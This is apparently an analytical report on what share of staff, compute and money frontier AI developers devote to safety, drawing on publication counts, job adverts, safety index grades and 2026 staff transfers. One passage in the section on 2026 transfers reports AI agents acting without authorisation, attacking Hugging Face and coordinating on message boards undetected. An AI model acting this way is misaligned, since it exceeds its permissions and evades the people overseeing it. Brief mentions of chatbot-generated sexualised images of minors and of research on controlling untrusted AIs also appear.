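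None of the fund's money is necessarily for safety. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic gave AI's effect on jobs as one example of what the fund might address. The fund will be a limited-liability company, which has no minimum payout, whereas an American charitable foundation must distribute at least 5 percent of its assets a year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when the shares move to a public charity, which would also be a sensible time to count the money as given.

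If the fund did pay out 5 percent a year and a tenth of that went to safety, safety work would receive $270 million a year. That is about $245,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people whom the 2025 analysis counted as working on AI safety worldwide, so one company's fund could pay for the entire field.

### Does the money make outsiders independent?

Supporters of such funding can point out that safety research needs money for salaries, chips and access to the newest models, all of which the developers have. A university group with a grant can choose questions that a company's managers would not approve. On this view, refusing the money would leave more of the research inside the companies, where outsiders have less influence over it.

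Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, said more neutrally that such control gives a fund's owners more flexibility in using its resources. That flexibility would let Anthropic stop funding a group whose findings embarrassed it. Even if it never did, researchers who depend on its grants might avoid subjects that could annoy it.

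How much a company's support compromises outside researchers' independence depends on the terms. When OpenAI gives money to the Alignment Project, a government institute chooses who receives it, so researchers have less reason to please OpenAI. Anthropic's fellows have more reason to please Anthropic, because they work with its staff and many would presumably like a job there. Their research may be excellent, but it is a poor substitute for an outside check on the company. Free model access falls between these two cases, because a company can withdraw it at any time and a researcher who studies that company's models can't get it elsewhere.

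If safety groups came to rely on a fund that holds Anthropic stock, rather than on cash grants, their budgets would rise and fall with the company's value. A group could then reduce its own income by calling for slower AI development or publishing evidence that a Claude model was dangerous. The fund could reduce this conflict of interest by selling its shares early and giving the proceeds to an independent body as a single endowment. Following Phil Buchanan's advice to support effective non-profits that already exist would also help, provided the money came as multi-year grants that the company could not cancel.

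## What do publications, job adverts and outside ratings show about each developer?

Anthropic ranks first in both a count of published safety papers and an expert panel's grades, the two public measures that cover the most developers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI follow, Meta is a distant fourth, and xAI and the Chinese developers are further behind. Neither measure shows the share of resources a company devotes to safety, because neither compares its safety work with its total resources.

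### The whole field

The best-known figure for safety's share of all AI research is 2 percent, from a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which searched the records of 260 million scholarly articles. According to Semafor, 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, compared with 1 percent of AI papers from China.

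ETO counted an article if experts would consider it highly relevant to AI safety. It had to write its own definition because, it said, the field has no authoritative journal or standard category in research databases. The definition is broad, so the 2 percent includes work on bias.

ETO estimated on its data page *AI safety*, last updated in December 2024, that researchers published 31,270 English-language articles on the subject between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number grew by 313 percent, or about fourfold. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research of all kinds more than doubled over the same years, so safety's share of it roughly doubled at most.

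Nearly all of these articles appeared before ChatGPT, so the figures are out of date. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later added data for 2023 and found an especially big jump that year, but still called safety "a drop in the bucket" of AI research.

A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers every paper accepted from 2019 through 2026 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using their titles and abstracts, a language model labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

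The two series together don't show that safety rose from 2 to 8 percent of AI research. The conferences accept only a small part of what researchers write, and the newer count probably used a narrower definition, because its 0.3 percent for 2019 is far below ETO's average. Both counts also include universities, so they are weak evidence about any one company. ETO did find that Google and Microsoft were among the biggest contributors to safety papers, but large companies publish more papers on most subjects.

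### Safety's share of company publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A language model sorted the titles, and Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how likely a publication was to be about safety at any given time.

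- **OpenAI:** The share was rising, and Finke thought the company did much better than its reputation.
- **Google DeepMind:** The share seemed to be rising slightly, but much of the company's work was on applications and experimental capabilities.
- **Anthropic:** The share showed a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that the company's reputation for safety dated mostly from 2023, and that people judging by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

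Finke said his own work accurately measured something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one post can change the share for a typical year by about 17 percentage points. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap.

The companies also publish different things. DeepMind's index lists papers, while the other two sets are blog posts, and OpenAI seems to reserve posts for more important work than Anthropic does. Finke therefore advised readers to discount the gap between DeepMind and the other two. He thought DeepMind's figure was the closest to the true share of researchers' time.

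He suggested that Anthropic's decline might be due to the teams behind products such as Claude Code starting to publish more. The missing alignment blog could also explain it, if Anthropic moved safety posts there over time. Neither explanation requires a cut in safety research, and a separate count of papers suggests there was none.

### A count of safety papers

That count comes from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute took a list that Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled for his website AI Lab Watch, extended it to May 2026 and added five companies. The list contains research that could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It leaves out capabilities research, papers on hallucinations, and the documents that companies publish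 alongside new models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published nearly twice as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, while Finke's curve for the company was falling. Both can be true if the company's other publications increased faster.

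In an earlier count, Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from the three leading companies combined, or 2.6 a month. The institute's list has a similar rate, with 56 papers from the same companies for 2023 and 2024, or 2.3 a month.

The institute's list has 33 Google DeepMind safety papers from 2023 to 2025, and Finke found 233 papers on the company's index for those years. If all 33 were on the index, safety papers made up roughly 14 percent of the total. The institute's criteria are fairly strict, so a broader definition of safety would give a higher figure.

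### Which topics get little attention?

Counts by topic show where a company's safety effort goes, even when the total is uncertain. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. So for each topic, they asked whether a company had a commercial reason to work on it, such as improving its reputation, complying with regulation or making its products more useful.

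"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identifies three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives for companies to study them. These are safety by design, multi-agent safety, and model organisms of misalignment, which are small examples of bad behaviour that researchers create to study.

Model organisms have since attracted more interest than forecast. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's fellows can now work on them, and that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor outsiders on the subject through a training programme called MATS. Both programmes also cover the control of untrusted AIs, on which the three companies had published nothing by July 2024. The institute does not list safety by design or multi-agent safety among the programmes' topics.

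### Why published research can mislead

Companies choose what to publish, and the choice affects the share. Let *s* be the true share of a company's research results that concern safety. Let *r* be how many times as likely the company is to publish a safety result as any other result. Then:

published share = r·s ÷ (r·s + 1 − s)

Suppose that 10 percent of a company's results concern safety. If the company is five times as likely to publish a safety result as any other result, safety results will make up 36 percent of its publications. If it is half as likely, they will make up 5 percent. Outsiders cannot work back from the published share to the 10 percent without knowing *r*, the ratio of the two publication rates.

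For research on the newest language models, *r* is probably well above 1, because a result that makes a model more capable is worth most to a company while its competitors don't have it. When a reader made this point, Finke replied that he would have expected successful capabilities research to be published after about six months. The reader doubted this and thought that only private data could answer the question. The reader added that many developers still publish commercially useful safety work.

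Companies also hold back some safety results, and Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them would help competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Published robustness research can help attackers get around a defence, whereas interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

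These pressures differ between companies, so they can distort how companies rank as well as the estimate for each one. The Google DeepMind safety researchers whom Finke knows seemed to have more difficulty than others in getting resources or permission to publish. DeepMind also publishes a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its papers. If two companies both had a true share of 10 percent, but *r* was 5 at one and 2 at the other, safety would make up 36 percent of the first company's publications and 18 percent of the second's.

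Finke's count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a long paper. He suggested counting research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by the number of authors. That would bring the count closer to a share of staff time, but it would still leave out any work the company didn't publish.

### What are the companies hiring for?

Job adverts are harder to keep secret than research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Denain and Hutcheson (2026), covers the roles that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Sales had become the largest category of advertised roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

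| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Part of this that helps customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson give no figure for safety. The research row sets a rough upper limit for safety research if they put all such roles in that category. Safety research could then account for at most 12 percent of Anthropic's adverts and 7 percent of OpenAI's. If a third of the research roles were for safety, the shares would be 4 percent and about 2 percent. The limit doesn't apply to broader definitions of safety work, since roles in security or content moderation would probably be in other categories.

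OpenAI's 21 adverts for work on its own chips made up 3 percent of its open roles, so it had about 700 in all. That implies roughly 200 adverts for sales, about four times the 50 or so for research of every kind.

But adverts describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it already has. One advert for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or to none, and a company may recruit well-known researchers without advertising. The figures are better evidence that sales hiring will increase total staff than that safety teams will shrink.

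### How the AI Safety Index treats resources

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest outside rating of AI developers, and Finke called it a much better version of his own study. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

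None of the 37 indicators measures the share of staff, compute or money that goes to safety. Companies rarely disclose such information, and the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess, for example, how much they spend on protecting models from theft. Resources affect the grades only indirectly. The experts see the count of safety papers, a summary of each company's support for outside researchers, and descriptions of its safety teams.

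The number of papers has little influence on the final score. It is one of four indicators in the area called existential safety, which covers extreme risks from future AI. If an expert weighted the four equally, the number of papers would determine about 4 percent of the overall score (one quarter of one sixth). The experts can choose their own weights, but the grades in this area suggest that a few papers make no difference, since Meta, with nine papers, got the same F as xAI, with none.

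The experts and the Future of Life Institute have sometimes commented on resources. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research". The Summer 2026 advice to xAI was to build a substantial safety team, because there was no evidence that it had a meaningful one. These comments fit the staff counts described earlier, but they are judgements rather than measurements.

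The institute's summary of support for outsiders lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, a large sum that the developers' accounts don't show. The figure comes from a website about grants rather than from Google, so it needs confirmation. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. It gives DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral some credit for releasing models that anyone can download and study, although they may do this for purely commercial reasons.

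### What the companies told the institute

The institute also asks companies directly about their safety staff. Its 2026 survey asked for the name and purpose of every team that works mainly on technical safety research, and roughly how many full-time technical staff each team has. These headcounts are almost exactly what outsiders have been trying to estimate.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" technical staff at its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects. Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named its teams without describing them. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

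Anthropic repeated, word for word, its answer to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). OpenAI evidently could have given a figure, since Kolter gave one in court in May 2026.

xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey at all. Willingness to answer changes from one edition to the next, however. In Summer 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu responded, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence about the size of its safety teams.

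### Do the measures rank the developers in the same order?

The table compares each developer's paper count with its ranking in the last two editions of the index. The Winter 2025 rankings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral.

| Developer | Place by safety papers | Place in index, Summer 2026 (score) | Place in index, Winter 2025 |
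|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (2.66) | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 (2.01) | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 (2.28) | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 (1.32) | 6 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 (0.87) | 8 |
| Z.ai | Joint 6 | 5 (0.88) | 5 |
| xAI | Joint 6 | 7 (0.65) | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Joint 6 | 8 (0.47) | 7 |
| Mistral | Joint 6 | 9 (0.33) | – |

The nine companies fall in much the same order whether ranked by number of papers or by Summer 2026 score, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.9. This agreement means less than it would if the experts had graded without seeing the paper counts. Both measures also depend on openness, so a company that did excellent safety research and published nothing would do badly on both.

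Anthropic's first place is the best-supported result. It has the most papers and the highest score in both editions of the index, and it had the largest research teams in the 2025 staff analysis. The main evidence against this result is Finke's declining curve, which has the most obvious gap in its data. But publishing the most papers doesn't mean that Anthropic devotes the largest share of its resources to safety. Nobody can turn the 46 papers into a share, because no comparable count of all research exists for the nine companies.

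Whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on the measure. DeepMind has published more safety papers, but it is a large research organisation that publishes more of everything. OpenAI scores higher in the index, but partly for reasons unrelated to resources, such as its published whistleblowing policy. The evidence doesn't show which of them puts more effort into safety.

Meta ranks fourth both by number of papers and in the latest index, but its rise from sixth place in the index is weak evidence about its resources for safety. The experts credited it with a more detailed safety framework and more testing, and it published only three safety papers in the first five months of 2026. Its earlier place was also nearly a tie, since in Winter 2025 only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth.

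xAI's fall is more meaningful, since its score dropped by 0.52 points, from 1.17 to 0.65. Among other things, the experts objected to its chatbot's production of sexualised images of real people, including minors. The company also has no published safety papers and no programme for outside researchers, so every available measure puts it far behind its American rivals.

The order of the Chinese companies is much less certain. Z.ai and Alibaba are 0.01 points apart in the index, and the experts thought that both scores mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. DeepSeek scores lower, but it published no safety framework and returned no survey, so the experts had little to grade. A count of papers can also miss large differences in staffing. Z.ai reports at least ten technical safety staff, several times as many as xAI's safety team had for most of 2025, yet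 the count is zero for both companies.

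## Has the share risen or fallen as developers grew?

At OpenAI, the share of staff who work on keeping advanced AI under control fell sharply between late 2023 and the summer of 2024. It has probably also fallen at Anthropic since the company was small. In the second half of 2026 both companies moved people or compute to safety, which probably raised their shares again, but neither has published the figures needed to say by how much. There is too little evidence to tell whether Google DeepMind's share has risen or fallen.

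### How a growing team can have a shrinking share

Suppose a safety team grows from 10 people to 100 while its company grows from 100 to 4,000. The team has ten times as many people, but its share has dropped from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. In general:

new share = old share × (growth factor of safety staff ÷ growth factor of all staff)

The safety team grew tenfold while the company grew fortyfold, so the team's share of staff fell from 10% to 10% × (10 ÷ 40) = 2.5%. The team would have needed 400 people to keep its old share. The company can truthfully say that it has expanded safety work tenfold, although it has also cut the share by three quarters.

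Much of the drop may come from hiring for roles outside research. If 80 of the original 100 staff and 1,000 of the later 4,000 were technical, the safety share of technical staff fell only from 12.5 to 10 percent. Sales was the largest category of advertised roles at Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, so a falling share of all staff doesn't by itself prove that safety work shrank relative to capabilities research.

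Some evidence suggests that safety's share of researchers has fallen across the field as a whole. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people doing technical safety research worldwide grew by 21 percent a year. A reader compared this with another estimate and concluded that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. At those rates, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve every five to ten years.

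The 21 percent growth rate is probably too low, because the analyst's method overstates the numbers for past years. The analyst's separate estimates of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26 percent a year, but some of that increase comes from adding organisations that the first count had missed.

### The first safety teams

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates his safety work to 2016 and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote that year with researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities. The paper was one of the first attempts to turn worries about advanced AI into experiments that machine-learning researchers could run.

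The 2025 analysis put the number of people in the world working on existential risk from AI in 2015 at about 50. A reader who was in the field then guessed that at most 30 did what he would have called existential risk work, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. DeepMind and OpenAI can therefore have had only a few safety researchers each, but neither seems to have published a headcount from those years.

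OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 listed a total staff of 52, so each full-time safety researcher made up almost 2 percent. Three would have made up about 6 percent, and six about 12 percent. At that size, one resignation could change the share more than several years of later growth.

### The departures that founded Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They felt that OpenAI was rushing to build a commercial product without putting safety first, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*.

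The departures lowered OpenAI's safety share only if safety workers were more common among the leavers than among the staff as a whole. Suppose OpenAI had 150 employees, 15 of them in safety, and ten people left. The share would fall from 10 to about 7 percent if five of the ten worked on safety, but would stay at 10 percent if only one did. Some of the people who actually left had helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, so the leavers were not all safety researchers.

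Anthropic's early share is also unclear. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company had "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gave no number, and "substantial" could mean 5 percent or 50. The fraction also includes informing the public and arguing for regulation, so it is broader than safety research.

A rough check on Anthropic suggests that the share has fallen. Glass.ai found 119 safety workers there in March 2026, which is 3 percent of an assumed staff of 4,000 or 6 percent of 2,000. Press reports put the company's staff at 160 in July 2023, so the same share then would have been only five to ten people. But one interpretability paper Anthropic published in October 2023 had more than 20 authors. Some of them helped only part of the time, but the company also had people working on alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities.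 It is hard to believe that they all amounted to fewer than ten full-time staff.

The check depends heavily on Glass.ai's count, which Anthropic says is much too low. If Anthropic had 400 safety staff out of 4,000 in 2026, its share was 10 percent. The same share in 2023 would have been 16 people, so the share might not have fallen.

Anthropic's reputation for safety may have made the share harder to maintain, because it also attracts people who do other work and so can help every department grow quickly. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. According to Mint, Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he was joining Anthropic partly because its values impressed him. He planned to return to hands-on research and did not describe it as safety research.

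### Google DeepMind

In a forum post in August 2024, leaders of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) By those figures, the team grew by about 90 percent in roughly 20 months.

The post gave no headcount, but the later estimates were 30 to 40 people. If the team was already that size in August 2024, it had roughly 16 to 21 people at the start of 2023. If it kept growing until 2025, the 2023 number was lower.

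The team kept its share over those 20 months only if the rest of the organisation grew by no more than 90 percent. That is far from certain, because in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. A merger can immediately lower the safety share even if nobody leaves the safety team, or raise it if the other group has proportionally more safety researchers. Without staff totals from before and after the merger, the team's growth rates don't show whether its share rose or fell.

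### OpenAI in 2024

The best evidence of a falling share comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This group worked on preventing future systems from causing catastrophes, which is close to the narrow definition of safety work.

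Press reports put OpenAI's total staff at about 770 in November 2023 and about 1,700 in September 2024. On those totals, the share working on safety fell from 3.9 percent to 0.9 percent. Even if all 30 safety staff had stayed, the share would have dropped to 1.8 percent because the rest of the company more than doubled. This growth lowered the share more than the departures did, but news coverage of the resignations missed it.

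Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and had already left when he gave the second number, although he still had friends working on AGI safety there. But his count fits other evidence. A fall from 30 to 16 means 14 departures, and Goldman names ten people who left, including the Superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo may be an eleventh. Roughly 25 members remained when OpenAI disbanded that team in May, and subtracting the other eight people on Goldman's list gives 17. Some of the eight may have worked elsewhere in the company or left before May, so the close match with Kokotajlo's 16 may be partly luck.

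Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". He blamed OpenAI's shift towards products and what he saw as a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems, but it did not dispute the numbers or offer its own.

The count may exaggerate the loss of safety work, since some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and other employees worked on the safety of current models. Goldman also cites the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought the threat to humanity was overhyped and AGI was decades away. On their view, a company that moved from AGI safety to the safety of current products would be correcting a mistake. But she points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of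 the most effective ways to stop today's models from producing racist language or instructions for bioweapons. Losing them could therefore make current products less safe too.

The field as a whole lost less than OpenAI did, because Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder also on Goldman's list, both went to Anthropic. Since Anthropic was the smaller company, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI raised Anthropic's share by more than they lowered OpenAI's.

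### The record from 2016 to 2026

A dash marks a figure that is missing from the public record or that nobody has published in a usable form.

| Date | Developer | Safety staff | All staff | Share | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI | – | 52 | – | – |
| 2016 | DeepMind | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | Anthropic | – | – | – | – |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | – | 160 | – | – |
| Around the start of 2024 | OpenAI | About 30 | About 770 | 3.9% | Narrow |
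| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16 | About 1,700 | 0.9% | Narrow |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 15 | – | – | Narrow |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 40 | – | – | Mostly narrow |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 30 | About 4,000 (2026) | 0.8% | Mostly narrow |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 119 | – | – | Broad |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | – | – | Middle |

Only OpenAI has two shares that use the same definition, and they are less than a year apart. The jump in its safety headcount from 15 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026 comes mostly from a change of definition. By contrast, Kokotajlo's count of 16 and the 2025 analysis's count of 15 both cover research on controlling advanced AI, though different people produced them using different methods. They suggest that this group stayed about the same size for a year. If OpenAI's total staff doubled in that time, the share of staff doing this research fell by another half, to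 under 0.5 percent.

There is no public data series on the share of compute that developers devote to safety. The available evidence consists of anonymous reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team received a small allocation, and Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026. These concern different companies and different totals, so they cannot show a trend.

### The transfers of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were moving resources to safety, after a summer in which AI agents had acted without authorisation. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked the research platform Hugging Face and coordinated on message boards without being detected, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

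| Announcement | What moved | Starting level | Permanent? | Narrow safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | About 150 product engineers | Not published | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI, September | 5 to 10 percent of compute | Not published | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Dozens of technical staff, with more than 100 to follow | Not published | Unclear | In part |

The 150 Anthropic product engineers who moved in August went to security, reliability and privacy, which count as safety work only under the broad definition. Security can still matter a great deal for safety, because a thief who steals a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November. But the move added nobody to alignment or interpretability,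 and the engineers could return to their old teams once the backlog of security flaws is fixed.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said in September that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of compute from training new models to safety. How much safety gained depends on what the 5 to 10 percent is a percentage of. The estimates in the table are based on the assumptions that half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, that training new models takes a fifth of the total, and that safety started with 3 percent. The 3 percent is half of Anthropic's 6 percent share of research compute, used because OpenAI has not published a figure of its own.

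| If Chen meant 5 to 10 percent of | Gain for safety, as a share of all compute | New safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 5 to 10 points | 8 to 13% |
| Research compute | 2.5 to 5 points | 5.5 to 8% |
| Compute for training new models | 1 to 2 points | 4 to 5% |

On the first and most natural reading, safety's share at least doubled in this example. If the share started at 1 percent, it rose at least sixfold. The sixfold rise is a larger multiple but leaves safety with less compute, so critics and supporters should both ask what the new share is rather than how much it changed.

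OpenAI said in August that safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to its compute use. If Chen's figure includes this monitoring, the whole shift could have gone to watching agents as they work, and none to alignment experiments.

The compute may also go back to model training. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed its next flagship model. A company that postpones a training run gives up little by lending the chips to safety researchers, but it will want them back once training starts, so a transfer that depends on a slowdown would end when the slowdown does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common "until shared safety bars are established".

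Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is arguably closer to safety in the narrow sense. Amodei said that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from three groups: reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) and inference. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. Most of those already moved came from teams that build and run new models, so moving them takes effort away from capabilities research, unlike the August transfer of product engineers.

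Press accounts differ on where these engineers are going. Deutscher writes that Anthropic will reassign them to its safety team, while Mathur writes that they will work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Of those four areas, only alignment and part of monitoring fit the narrow definition.

The split between the four areas is unknown, but it matters because only alignment counts toward the narrow share. If "dozens" means 50 people, the total is 150. If they are divided equally between the areas and Anthropic has 4,000 employees, alignment would gain about 37 people. Added to the 40 researchers in the 2025 count, they would raise the narrow share from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. Under the broad definition, all 150 would count, as would the 150 product engineers from August. Added to Glass.ai's 119, these 300 people would raise the broad share from 3 percent to 10.5 percent.

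Doubling alignment staff might only allow alignment research to keep pace with capabilities. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. If alignment research got no such help, it would need twice the staff to keep the same pace relative to capabilities. AI tools do help with some safety work, such as rewriting insecure software, so the staff needed is probably lower.

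Anthropic also now gives its safety, alignment and security staff first use of any model that advances the frontier. They can use it as soon as the company clears it for internal use, but the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. If such a model appears every four months, these staff would have the newest one to themselves for at most 12 percent of the time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would be half to three quarters of the four months. The rule doesn't change anyone's job, and capabilities researchers can keep working with older models. Amodei called the 14-day rule an experiment that the company may extend.

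Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay of the next model's training from November to January. He gave no date for returning the transferred staff to their old teams. Pre-training specialists have less to do while the run is on hold, but Anthropic will need them again when it starts, so there may be pressure to move them back early. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, said the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". His account predates the transfers, and conditions may have improved since. The announcement is weaker evidence than whether the transferred staff are still doing safety work once the new model is in training.

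## How well can outsiders measure the share?

Outsiders can estimate the share of Anthropic's compute that goes to safety to within a factor of about four, and the share of its staff to within a factor of about eight. Estimates for the other developers are worse, mainly because none of them has published a measured compute figure. Outsiders can count a company's total staff and chips fairly well, but have much more trouble finding out which of them are devoted to safety.

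### Which way each method errs

The sizes in the table are rough judgements based on disagreements between sources and on worked examples, because nobody has a true figure to compare the estimates with.

| Method | Usual error | Rough size | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public profiles | Too low | 1.5 to 3 times | Generic job titles and missing profiles |
| Job adverts | Too low while sales teams grow | 2 times | Adverts show new jobs, not existing staff |
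| Publications | Too high | Up to 3 or 4 times | Companies keep capabilities results secret |
| Company surveys | Too high on average | 1.5 times | Companies with good numbers are likelier to answer |
| Leaks | Too low | 2 times or more | Sources see one team and may have grievances |
| Financial filings | Either way | 2 times | No line for safety, so analysts have to guess |
| Self-reports | Too high | Up to 2 times | The company picks the definition and the period |

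Counts based on public profiles can also be too high. The Glass.ai figures, which Olson herself called "a rough estimate", included temporary staff. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out a larger overcount. The paper credited the reader's research centre with 25 people, but only about a quarter of them worked on the risks of advanced AI. An analyst who counted a company's whole trust and safety department as AI safety staff would make the same mistake.

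The safety share of a company's job adverts can differ from the safety share of its staff. A company with 4,000 staff, 200 of them in safety, might advertise 1,000 jobs, 20 of them in safety. Safety then makes up 2 percent of the adverts but 5 percent of the staff. Even if the company fills every job, the safety share of staff falls only to 4.4 percent.

Surveys can overstate the share if companies that devote more to safety are more likely to reply. For example, if nine companies had safety shares of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 percent, and only the four above the average replied, the survey average would be 7.5 percent, while the true average would be 5. Leaks tend to understate the share, because people rarely contact journalists to say that their team has enough chips.

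Self-reports tend to make the company look good, though Anthropic's rule for work that helped safety and capabilities equally lowered its safety figure. Staff can also overestimate their own progress. The median estimate among Anthropic's employees was that AI had quadrupled their productivity, which the company thinks is probably too high, according to The Decoder.

### A range for Anthropic

The table combines low and high values for Anthropic. The staff figures are shares of all employees, using the broad definition of safety work.

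| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| All staff | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| **Safety share of staff** | **2.5%** | **20%** | **8** |
| Safety share of research compute | 3% | 8% | 2.7 |
| Research's share of all compute | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
| **Safety share of all compute** | **1.8%** | **6.4%** | **3.6** |

The low value for safety staff allows for the possibility that Glass.ai wrongly included some of its 119 people. The high value assumes that Glass.ai missed more than two thirds of the real total. The 3 and 8 percent are the low and high values from the earlier estimate of Anthropic's spending. The range for research's share extends above and below 73 percent, the figure implied by Gan's limit on paying customers' share.

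The number of safety staff contributes most to the width of the staff range. If Anthropic published its exact number of employees, the range would still span a factor of four. If it instead published an exact count of its safety staff, the range would shrink to a factor of two. Since the factors multiply, logarithms give each one's contribution:
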